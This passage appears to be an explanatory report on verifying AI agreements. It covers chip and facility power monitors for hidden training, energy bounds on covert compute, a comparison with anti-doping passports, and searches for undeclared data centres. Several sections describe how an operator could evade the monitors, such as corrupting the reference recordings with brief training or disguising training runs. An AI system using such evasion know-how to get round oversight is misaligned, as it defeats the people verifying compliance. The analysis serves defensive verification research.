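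On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training among periods of serving. Four were cut short by the end of a recording, and the monitor found the other 188 with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of these, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted them as found after checking that the monitor flagged at most a fifth of the windows in the gaps between episodes, which seems fair. The monitor is in any case far faster than an agreement would need, since a large model takes weeks or months to train.

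The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idling and only 28 minutes were serving, which is the harder case. With no false alarms, a rough 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the hours watched. For serving, that is 3 ÷ 0.475, or 6.3 an hour, so the true rate could be far higher than the overall rate suggests.

The threshold was also partly a result of luck. On the test day, the check flagged only 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones, well under the 5% that the threshold allows. These rates were low because the idle chip behaved oddly on the day Kimpson set the threshold, when 9% of its windows scored above the threshold and pushed it up. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but less room to catch hidden training. The hidden window that looked most like declared work scored 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629. When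 Kimpson resampled the two recordings used to set the threshold, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641.

### What an alarm means

Kimpson also fitted a classifier to recordings from the same chip, and it too found all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of serving and none while the chip idled, but there is too little data to say which design raises fewer false alarms.

The designs differ more in what their alarms mean. An alarm from a working classifier means training, while an alarm from the signature check means only undeclared activity. When the chip did work that was neither declared nor AI, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarm. The check was right, because nobody had declared that work, but an inspector looking for hidden training would have found none. A higher score doesn't make training more likely either, because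 hidden training, open training and the unrelated work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The check even flagged a run that performed the training computations but discarded every update, so that no model changed.

An overseer might therefore prefer the classifier, whose answer is closer to what the agreement forbids. But it has to work on chips and workloads other than those it was fitted to. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested them on the new recordings. The version fitted to disguises caught all three runs in which training ran alongside serving, but it also flagged every window of innocent prefill as training. The version fitted without disguises flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. Some of these errors may come from the rebuild, which was only 91% accurate on Gargiulo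 and Kulp's own recordings, against 97% for the original. Still, an overseer using either version at a new site would not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

The signature check avoids this problem because the overseer records the reference on the same chip it will monitor. It is also harder to fool in principle, because a violator has to make hidden training look like one particular company's declared work, not just unlike training. But the check requires the operator to declare everything it does and the overseer to trust the reference.

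### Loud and silent failure

The reference consists of the recordings used to fit the model and the recordings used to set the threshold. Kimpson damaged each part to see what would happen.

Suppose the operator declares decode, prefill and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. With this reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, even though nobody had cheated. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but everyone can tell that something is wrong, and the inspectors can go back and record the rest.

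Suppose that they add idling to the recordings that set the threshold but forget to add it to those the model is fitted to. The model then gives idling high scores. Half of the threshold recordings are idle, and the rule allows only 5% of all the threshold recordings to exceed the threshold, so the threshold rises from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor misses all 188 episodes of hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. From the outside, this looks the same as a compliant operator and a working monitor. The higher threshold also hides another gap in the reference, because prefill is missing from both sets of recordings and should set off alarms, but doesn't.

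An operator could bring about a silent failure deliberately by training a model while the inspectors record the reference. It would take very little training. The clean threshold set has 340 windows, of which the top 17 lie above the line. Add 18 windows of training, all of which score higher than nearly all the declared work, and their share of the enlarged set is

18 ÷ (340 + 18) ≈ 5.03%

In a reference of about half an hour, eighteen windows of training, or 90 seconds, now fill the top 5% of scores by themselves, so the alarm threshold rises to the lowest training scores. In Kimpson's experiment, detection of the hidden run that most resembled serving fell from 100% to zero.

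By the same calculation, a threshold that produces fewer false alarms also makes the reference easier to corrupt. With the threshold at the top 1%, four windows are enough to hide that run from the monitor, compared with 38 at the top 10%. Kimpson tried only percentile thresholds, and another rule might work better.

If the recordings used to fit the model include training, the model treats training as normal. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor flagged none of a separate run of ordinary training.

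Inspectors could solve this by making sure that the operator cannot train anything during the recording, but they would have to control what the chip does for a while, which is a form of direct access. The signature check therefore still requires access, mostly at the start. Similarly, inspectors who compare warheads with a template must first know that the template is a real warhead. One visit is unlikely to be enough. Kimpson made a small reference from about four minutes of decode on a single day, and it wrongly flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run.

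### Checking that the monitor still works

A monitor that raises no alarms may be broken, so the overseer has to test it with a positive control. This is a known violation fed to the monitor on purpose, like pressing the test button on a smoke alarm. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of open, undisguised training, while the monitor blinded by idling flagged 0.17%, so one short test would have exposed the fault.

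The same test would not have exposed the 18 tainted windows. Open training scores well above declared work, and the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of it with the threshold at the lower edge of the training scores. An inspector would have passed the monitor while it was missing every window of the disguised run. The control has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training that the overseer fears would.

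This makes the signature check somewhat less appealing. Its main advantage is that the overseer can fit it without examples of forbidden work. But testing whether it works requires examples of well-disguised training, so the overseer has to guess how a violator would disguise it, which is the same guess that makes classifiers fragile. A poor guess does less harm in a test than in the detector itself, because the check can still catch a disguise that nobody thought of, although the overseer would not know that it could.

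None of Kimpson's disguises was designed to beat this check, and they did not include the one that had caused the most trouble for the earlier classifiers. All of the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters. The results are therefore good evidence that the idea can work on one chip against an operator who isn't trying very hard, but weak evidence that it would work against a government that has studied the detector and can run whatever it likes.

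### From one chip to a data centre

A large training run uses thousands of chips. If Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours held for 1,000 chips, each with its own sensor, the overseer would get

1,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 114 false alarms an hour

or about 2,700 a day. No inspectorate could look into them all, and one that tried would soon stop taking alarms seriously. To bring this down to one a week, the false-alarm rate per chip would have to fall by a factor of about 19,000. Even proving that it had fallen so far would be a large job. By the rule of three divided by the hours watched, it would take about 504,000 chip-hours without a single false alarm, or three weeks on all 1,000 chips, and somebody would have to be sure that nobody was training on them in the meantime.

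The calculation also understates the number of alarms, because it counts only those set off by declared work. Every new model, software update or unplanned repair that the operator forgot to declare would set off more.

The monitor needs only seconds to raise an alarm, but an overseer looking for a training run that lasts months could collect evidence for hours. It could also put one meter on the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) combines these two ideas. When many chips train one model together, they all compute at once and then exchange results, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the power use of the whole facility rises and falls with it. The exact pace drifts, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a tone through noise as its frequency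 slowly changes.

In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. One-second averages smooth out much of the cycle, and detection drops to about a third.

A 1% rate is still too high for long use, since a day contains 288 such windows and an innocent facility would produce about three false flags. So Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate for the whole run. For each window they work out p, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a multiplier:

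e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window in the top 1% gives a multiplier of 5, and a typical one, with p = 0.5, gives about 0.7. The overseer updates the product of these multipliers after each window and raises an alarm when it passes 1,000. For an innocent facility the multiplier averages 1, so the product does not tend to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the overseer watches. Two windows that score above all 5,000 innocent comparison windows are enough to pass 1,000, so a blatant violation could set off the alarm within ten minutes.

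This rule is also much better at catching disguised training. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of single windows, but the rule caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. In small experiments on a real chip, the operator using that disguise also needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

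However, all the power readings in this study are simulated. The training half of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the serving half themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. The false-alarm rate therefore applies to a simulated data centre running only permitted work. Real data centres have other sources of regular power cycles. A GPU's power controller can produce a slow cycle, and a company that processes documents in bulk overnight may run its chips in step without training anything. An alarm from this meter is therefore evidence of a steady cycle like that of training, which may have another cause.

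### How much computing a meter can rule out

Some proposed agreements would limit the computing used for training rather than forbid training altogether. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips and found that a power meter would be a poor way to check such a limit, even though every operation uses energy.

Even within one number format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An overseer who knows only what the operator declared has to accept any energy total that the declared work could explain at the high end of that range. If the work actually ran at the low end, the operator could use the difference to power hidden operations, which can need as little as about 0.51 picojoules each.

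The worst case comes when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The spare energy then covers hidden work equal to

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of that capacity. Uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. In other words, the meter can't rule out hidden work greater than everything the chip could have done in the declared format. (The total can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast.) This bound assumes that every quantity takes its most convenient value at once, which may be impossible in practice. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran real workloads that hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity and still passed the energy test.

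They could lower the bound to 0.059 by adding every restriction they considered. The overseer would have to re-run the declared work on its own hardware, know the chip's clock speed (which no deployable method can yet verify), and assume that hidden work needs at least as many resources per operation as the two pieces of a language model they measured.

A meter is therefore more useful for enforcing a ban on training than for enforcing a cap on its size. Under a ban, any training cycle is suspicious. If a facility may train small models, the cycle will be there anyway, and the overseer has to work out the size of the run, which the energy total barely constrains.

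## Turning an unusual reading into a probability

An alarm from a power meter means only that a reading is unusual. To accuse someone, an overseer has to turn that reading into a probability of a violation. Sport has had to do this for individual athletes. In 2009 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, a running record of an athlete's blood and urine values. Anti-doping bodies can ban an athlete based on that record without finding a drug.

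Testing for the drug itself is more direct, but the drug disappears quickly. The classic doping drug in endurance sport is EPO, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce more red blood cells. Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, gave EPO to trained cyclists and found that urine tests worked best two to six days after an injection and much less well outside that window. The extra red cells, however, can stay in the blood for about four months.

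### What doping does to blood

The blood passport has two main markers. One is the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. The other is the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin with the percentage of red cells that are newly made, known as reticulocytes. Masillo, Vyltanioti and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Computation of Copula-based Multivariate Models with an Application to Doping Detection*, give the formula:

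OFF-score = 10 × haemoglobin − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with haemoglobin of 15 grams per decilitre (g/dl) and 1% reticulocytes scores 90. Suppose this athlete takes EPO for some weeks and stops before a race. Haemoglobin is still high, perhaps 16.5 g/dl, but the surplus of red cells suppresses the production of new ones, and reticulocytes drop to 0.4%. The score is now 165 − 38, or 127. A blood transfusion has much the same effect.

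### From a population range to a personal one

A haemoglobin value that is normal for one athlete can be strange for another. WADA's statistical model therefore assumes that each athlete has a personal average, and that individual readings scatter around it. Before the first sample, the model has only figures for similar people. Deliu and Liseo (2024), in *A Multivariate Copula-based Bayesian Framework for Doping Detection*, give an example of 149 grams per litre for white men aged 19 to 24 who do non-endurance sports at low altitude. Each new sample then moves the estimate towards the athlete's own readings:

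estimated average = w × (athlete's average so far) + (1 − w) × (population average)

w = n ÷ (n + s² ÷ t²)

Here n is the number of readings, s is the usual scatter of one athlete's readings, and t is the spread of personal averages across the population. The real model also estimates s, but fixed values are enough to show how it works.

If s is 6 g/l and t is 8 g/l (invented but plausible values), the range that should contain 99% of clean readings is 123 to 175 g/l for the first sample. After four readings that average 140, w is 0.88, the estimated average is 141, and the range is 124 to 158. A reading of 165 would have been inside the first range but is outside this one. Twenty readings with the same average only narrow the range to 124 to 156, so most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. More samples can't narrow it much further because the athlete's day-to-day variation remains.

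The personal range is based on the athlete's own earlier readings, so if an athlete dopes steadily from the first sample, the range forms around doped values. Reference recordings for an AI chip have the same weakness if hidden training was running when they were made.

### From a flag to a charge

WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, which replaces the 2023 edition, sets each range so that 99% of normal readings are expected to fall inside it, with the rest split evenly above and below. If either main marker falls outside its range, an expert must review the passport without knowing whose it is. The expert can classify the passport as normal, suspicious, likely due to doping or likely due to a medical condition.

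If the answer is "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without seeing the first opinion. The case goes forward only if all three agree. They then review the full file, including laboratory records, and write a joint report. The athlete receives the report and can offer an explanation, and the experts then reconsider. If they are still unanimous, the anti-doping body brings a charge. Otherwise, it can order more tests or use the passport alongside other evidence.

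Much of the experts' work is ruling out innocent explanations, such as dehydration. Haemoglobin is measured as a concentration, so if an athlete loses fluid equal to 5% of their blood volume, their reading rises from 140 to about 147 g/l without any new red cells. The reticulocyte percentage barely changes, because it is a share of the red cells, and this helps an expert recognise the cause.

Altitude is harder to rule out. Thin air makes the body produce more of its own EPO, and production drops when the athlete comes back down, so a mountain training camp can resemble a course of the drug. Illness, bleeding and blood donation can also alter the markers. Experts can ask for training information, competition schedules and medical details to check these possibilities. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of such causes, still describes the passport's method of setting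 personal limits as "rather robust".

At a hearing, the anti-doping body has to prove its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". Under the World Anti-Doping Code, this standard is stricter than the balance of probabilities but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 10,000 athletes each give one sample, and the test detects 40% of dopers and falsely flags 1% of clean athletes. If 10% of the athletes dope, the test flags 400 of the 1,000 dopers and 90 of the 9,000 clean athletes, so 82% of the flags are right. If only 1% dope, it flags 40 of the 100 dopers and 99 of the 9,900 clean athletes, so 29% of the flags are right.

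A 1% false-alarm rate means that a clean athlete has a 1% chance of being flagged. People often take it to mean that a flagged athlete is 99% likely to be guilty, but the chance that a flagged athlete is clean is a different quantity, and in the second example it is 71%. This mistake appears even in WADA's own rules, which describe a value outside the 99% range as having a "1:100 chance or less that this result is due to normal physiological variation". The model actually calculates how often normal variation would produce a value that extreme.

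The real false-alarm rate is also probably above 1%. The model assumes normal physiology, so illness raises the rate, as does altitude if the model doesn't fully allow for it. Deliu and Liseo also point out that WADA tests the two main markers separately, so a clean athlete has two chances to be flagged. (The overall chance is less than double, because haemoglobin is part of both markers.) At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the share of correct flags in the second example would fall from 29% to 17%.

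The experts therefore have to add a good deal of evidence. The Code doesn't define comfortable satisfaction as a probability, but suppose it meant a 95% probability of doping. The experts' further evidence would then need a likelihood ratio of about 4 if 10% of athletes dope, or about 47 if 1% do. It would also have to be new evidence, such as the athlete's altitude records or the pattern of reticulocytes over several months, because looking again at the same outlying value adds nothing.

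WADA's rules partly reflect this. According to a comment in them, the expert's opinion ultimately depends on the likelihood ratio. But the rules also require experts to judge whether a passport is "highly likely the result of" doping, which they can't do from a likelihood ratio without some idea of how common doping is. Two experts could agree on the likelihood ratio but disagree about whether the athlete doped, because they have different estimates of how widespread doping is in the sport.

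The base rate of doping is hard to establish because dopers don't report themselves. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* estimates it by comparing the blood scores of athletes at two major events with those of a simulated reference population. This method doesn't require identifying any individual doper, but the result depends heavily on the simulation. For example, the researchers knew the athletes' countries but not their ethnicity, so they estimated ethnicity from general population figures in the CIA's World Factbook.

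### Testing the same athlete again and again

The examples so far give each athlete one sample, but a passport contains many. If a clean athlete has a 1% chance of a flag at each reading and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one flag in ten readings is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

About 960 out of 10,000 clean athletes would therefore be flagged at some point. The tennis player Simona Halep had 51 valid samples in her passport, according to National Law Review. At 1% per reading, a clean athlete with that many samples would have a 40% chance of at least one flag.

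*Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*, a paper sympathetic to its subject, describes a banned athlete with 43 valid samples. Two of his haemoglobin values fell outside his personal range, and he had legally donated blood before one of them. A clean athlete with 43 readings has about a 35% chance of at least one outlier, so the other haemoglobin value is weak evidence by itself. But two of his reticulocyte values were also out of range, and experts judge the shape of the whole profile, so counting haemoglobin outliers can't settle the case.

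The simplest correction for repeated testing is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of readings. To keep the total at 1% over ten readings, the overseer would allow 0.1% at each, which makes the test less sensitive. If doping shifts a reading by three times its normal scatter, the overseer would catch it about 66% of the time with a 99% range but only 39% of the time with a 99.9% range. This correction also requires knowing the number of readings in advance, and the overseer can't know how many samples an athlete will give in a career.

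Another solution is to treat the whole record as one test. *Z-scores-based methods and their application to biological monitoring* proposes a statistic built on the largest deviation in an athlete's record. An overseer can compare that deviation with the largest ones in clean records of the same length, since longer records tend to contain bigger deviations. A third solution, the running product of multipliers that Kimpson and colleagues used for data-centre power, has the advantage of working however long the overseer watches.

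WADA keeps the 99% limit for single readings no matter how many an athlete has given. It also tests up to the last five readings together. Under the 2023 rules, a sequence went to an expert automatically if it had less than a one in 1,000 chance of arising normally. The 2027 rules drop that figure and let the unit that manages the passport decide whether an expert should look. A limit that isn't corrected for the number of readings is reasonable when a flag leads only to a blind review, as long as the reviewers take that number into account.

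### Claudia Pechstein

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater with five Olympic titles, had never failed a drug test when the International Skating Union (ISU) banned her for two years in 2009. Infobae's *Claudia Pechstein loses doping appeal* (2021) reports that the ISU had judged her blood profile abnormal after a series of tests. Her level of reticulocytes, which are immature red blood cells, was unusually high. The ISU brought the case under its own blood-profiling programme, before the World Anti-Doping Agency's passport procedure took effect.

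Pechstein appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which decided that a blood disorder could not explain her values. The court upheld the ban, and the Swiss Federal Tribunal twice upheld the court's ruling, according to AP's *CAS defends its position in Claudia Pechstein doping case*.

She then spent years suing the ISU for damages in Germany. In October 2024 a Munich court encouraged the two sides to settle, and Pechstein and her father were afterwards tested at a Swiss hospital. The ISU announced a settlement in March 2025. According to its statement (ISU, 2025), the hospital found that she had a mild form of dehydrated hereditary stomatocytosis, an inherited disorder in which red cells break down early and the marrow makes new ones faster to replace them. This can raise the reticulocyte percentage. In the statement, the ISU recognised her sporting achievements but did not declare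 her innocent or say whether so mild a form could account for her 2009 readings.

It is tempting to dismiss a disorder this rare, but the athletes whose blood looks abnormal are exactly the ones most likely to have it. Suppose that one athlete in 10,000 has a disorder that always produces a certain profile. Suppose also that one athlete in 100 dopes, but only one doper in 100 ends up with that profile. Each explanation then accounts for one athlete in 10,000, and the odds between them are even. (These numbers are invented, and the true ones for Pechstein's profile are unknown.)

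Requiring three experts to agree might not have helped her. Suppose each expert wrongly sees doping in 10% of innocent profiles. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong about only 0.1% of innocent profiles. But they study the same data and have similar training. If they all misread the same profiles, perhaps because none of them has come across a particular disorder, all three will be wrong about 10%.

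### Measuring error rates on known cases

These calculations are of little use unless the detection and false-alarm rates are accurate. An overseer can measure those rates properly only on cases where the truth is known, which is rare for elite athletes.

Heuberger and colleagues created their own known cases by randomly assigning 48 cyclists to weekly injections of EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. One dropped out. Two evaluators from a passport unit in Ghent then examined the blood profiles without knowing who had received what. The passport method flagged 21 of the 23 EPO users (91.3%), but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%. The 21 include profiles that the evaluators called only suspicious, which under WADA's rules would lead to more tests and not to a charge. WADA's software was not available for the study, so the researchers built an imitation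 in Excel.

The urine tests in the same trial detected 59% to 64%, but those figures are per sample and the passport figure is per person, so they don't show that the passport is better. The main urine test also wrongly flagged 4.3% of the samples from people on placebo, and a second analysis cleared all of them. A laboratory can get fresh evidence about the drug by retesting a urine sample, but a second opinion on a passport relies on the same blood values as the first.

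The cyclists also differed from real dopers in ways that probably made them easier to catch. They took doses that the researchers chose, gave blood roughly every two weeks, and had no reason to hide anything. Some real dopers take small, frequent doses to keep their blood values steady. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes an earlier study by Ashenden and colleagues in which ten athletes received such micro-doses twice a week for eight weeks. The passport method flagged none of them. For a 70 kg athlete, the doses would total 2,800 to 4,200 units a week, compared with an average of 6,000 in the cyclists' trial. Ashenden's team took no samples after the injections stopped, when falling reticulocytes might have exposed some of them.

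The published detection rates therefore range from 0% to 91%, depending on how people dope and when they are tested. In the example where 1% of athletes dope and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a detection rate of 91% would make 48% of flags correct. With a detection rate of 5%, only about 5% of flags would be correct, and nearly all the dopers would pass.

Using athletes who have already been caught as the known cases creates a different problem, because it can't show how many dopers the old and new methods would both miss. Masillo and colleagues, whose work WADA helped to fund, tested a method that uses haemoglobin and the OFF-score together. It flagged 85% to 86% of blood values from athletes convicted on passport evidence. But the researchers took those values from court rulings and tried to select the ones described there as abnormal, so the result shows that the new method largely agrees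 with the old one.

Their false-alarm rate of 4.0% to 4.5% is also less informative than it looks. They built a range meant to contain 95% of readings from 23 Italian athletes and then tested it on the same readings, so we would expect a rate close to 5%. The method flagged 8% to 9% of the women's readings and none of the men's, so a woman who relied on the overall rate would seriously underestimate her own risk of a false alarm.

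Public records of bans have a similar flaw. *Performance Anomaly Detection in Athletics* (2026) compares eight methods for spotting suspicious performances among 31,604 athletes and checks them against sanction records. An athlete who dopes without being caught counts as clean in those records. When a method correctly flags such an athlete, the result counts as a false alarm, so the best method could look worse than one that flags only athletes who have already been caught.

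### What the passport misses and what it is good for

The main criticism of the passport is that careful dopers can stay inside their personal ranges. According to *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, micro-doses can increase the total amount of haemoglobin in the body by up to 10%, and a 5% increase is enough to improve performance. If so, the passport limits how much athletes can dope, but they can still dope enough to improve their performance.

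The passport's defenders reply that catching people is only part of its purpose. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* cites more than 180 rule violations since the passport began, and argues that it also deters athletes from doping or at least makes them dope less. The number of violations is poor evidence of accuracy, because it includes any wrongful convictions and leaves out everyone the passport missed. The deterrence argument is more plausible, since the move to micro-doses suggests that dopers take monitoring seriously. But nobody has measured how many athletes the passport has deterred from doping entirely, and the same review calls the reduction in doping "putative".

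The defenders' best argument is that the passport shows whom to test for drugs. Between 2012 and 2017, anti-doping laboratories tested 200,451 urine samples for EPO and similar drugs, and 305 were positive, or about one in 657, according to Heuberger and colleagues. In the example where 1% of athletes dope, a flagged athlete has a 29% chance of doping, 29 times that of an athlete picked at random. That is far too low for a ban, but it is a very good reason to collect urine from the athlete over the next few days. Athletes who micro-dose well enough to avoid a flag won't be targeted for these tests unless an expert notices something odd within the normal range or somebody informs on them.

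## Combining weak signs to look for hidden data centres

An overseer can use a power meter to detect a training run only if it knows which building to meter, and operators' records cover only declared sites. A state that wanted to break an AI agreement could let inspectors watch every data centre it had declared and train its model somewhere else. The overseer would then have to judge whether an undeclared site exists.

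No single sign is likely to settle whether a site contains a hidden data centre. A large cluster (thousands of AI chips working together) needs electricity, cooling, staff and the chips themselves. All of these leave traces, but smelters, hospitals and legal data centres leave similar ones.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Cooling is the sign researchers have studied most. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling machinery, usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, looks for this machinery in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.

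To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans. It has worked out from the specifications of hundreds of products how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The power that the computers use, called IT power, is then

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is between 1 and about 1.4, because the units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then infers the likely type of chip from the owner and the date, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. It reports the result in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match the site's peak performance.

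At a Google data centre in Omaha, for example, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site states how much water the towers can handle, which implies a cooling capacity of about 212 MW.

The estimates are not always that close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure, and it expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data. Even so, the estimates are accurate enough for many purposes. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese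 site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. A factor of 1.4 either way gives 121 to 238 MW, and even the lower figure is far more than a university cluster uses.

The error range assumes that the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some buildings also lack visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside, even though Amazon isn't trying to hide it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that massive chillers are hard to hide, which is true of most large AI sites.

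An image also can't show who uses a site or what they use it for. AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret, so Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who is using a building it has measured accurately. Heat images taken by drones can help show that a site is running, but not what it is running, since a building that serves a chatbot gives off heat too.

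Measuring a known site is also much easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI mostly learns of data centres from company announcements, news stories and its earlier research. It recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after the press reported that they were in the area. A state would not announce a secret cluster. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing (range 30% to 79%). Most of the rest is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden, so a site's absence from the database is no reason to suspect it.

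### How large a site has to be before it shows

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how quickly detection gets harder as sites shrink. The table summarises the estimates for three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
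| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis.

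The evidence available to an overseer depends on who cooperates. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones give sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace to them. Electricity records can expose a site that looks ordinary from above, but the utility has to share them, and an operator can avoid the utility by generating its own power. Even in these records, a steady load of 10 MW is not very distinctive. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than that, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of innocent sites to rule out.

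Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, which could help detect an underground site that satellites cannot see. They have to be close to the site, so they are useful for checking a suspected location but not for searching a country. Intercepting internet traffic is even less promising, because the chips exchange training data over the site's internal network.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an overseer could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody were hiding them. If someone were hiding sites, the overseer could not rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The second conclusion is the relevant one for a state suspected of cheating, but it is less certain because Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not investigate concealment in much depth.

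Whether this is good enough depends on what the agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a limit of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that peak, they would reach a limit of 10²⁵ in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 million seconds

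or about two weeks. They would need about four years to reach 10²⁷. But a cluster of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, could pass 10²⁴ in two weeks. Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on the loosest of these limits, at least if the state isn't hiding much, and close to useless for the strictest.

Smaller sites also have fewer employees who might report them. Suppose that each employee of a secret cluster has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 87% with 200 employees and 18% with 20. A state would presumably choose staff who were less likely to talk, and Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Overseers can also watch where AI researchers work. Specialists who all stop publishing in the same year may have joined a secret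 project, or a company that doesn't publish.

### Counting the missing chips

An overseer can also work out how many chips are unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator may not need a large building. Chip production is fairly easy to estimate because few companies can make advanced chips.

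Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that much of this remainder could also be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

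The missing million are described as chips, but the unit appears to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's AI computing, which implies a total of about 22 million. One newer chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents, so the missing million could be fewer than half a million physical chips.

A bound of a million H100-equivalents is very loose. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which must therefore have about 1.2 million. The subtraction can rule out only a secret site about as large as that one, which satellites would probably spot anyway. But the million could also be split among a hundred sites of 10,000 each, all near the limit of what satellites can find.

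The remainder is also the difference between two large estimates, so small errors in either have a big effect on it. A 5% error in the production total would be a million chips, as many as the overseer is looking for. Some chips in that total will also be in transit from a factory or waiting to be installed.

A bigger weakness is that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips but not where they are. A well-known company could put its chips in an undeclared building, and they would never appear among the missing million. An overseer who suspects a particular state should therefore count every unlocated chip in that state's hands. For China, this means starting with the 1.12 million and adding smuggled chips, which that figure excludes. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000, which brings the total to about 1.8 million before the overseer subtracts the chips at known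 sites such as Horinger.

### What trade records add

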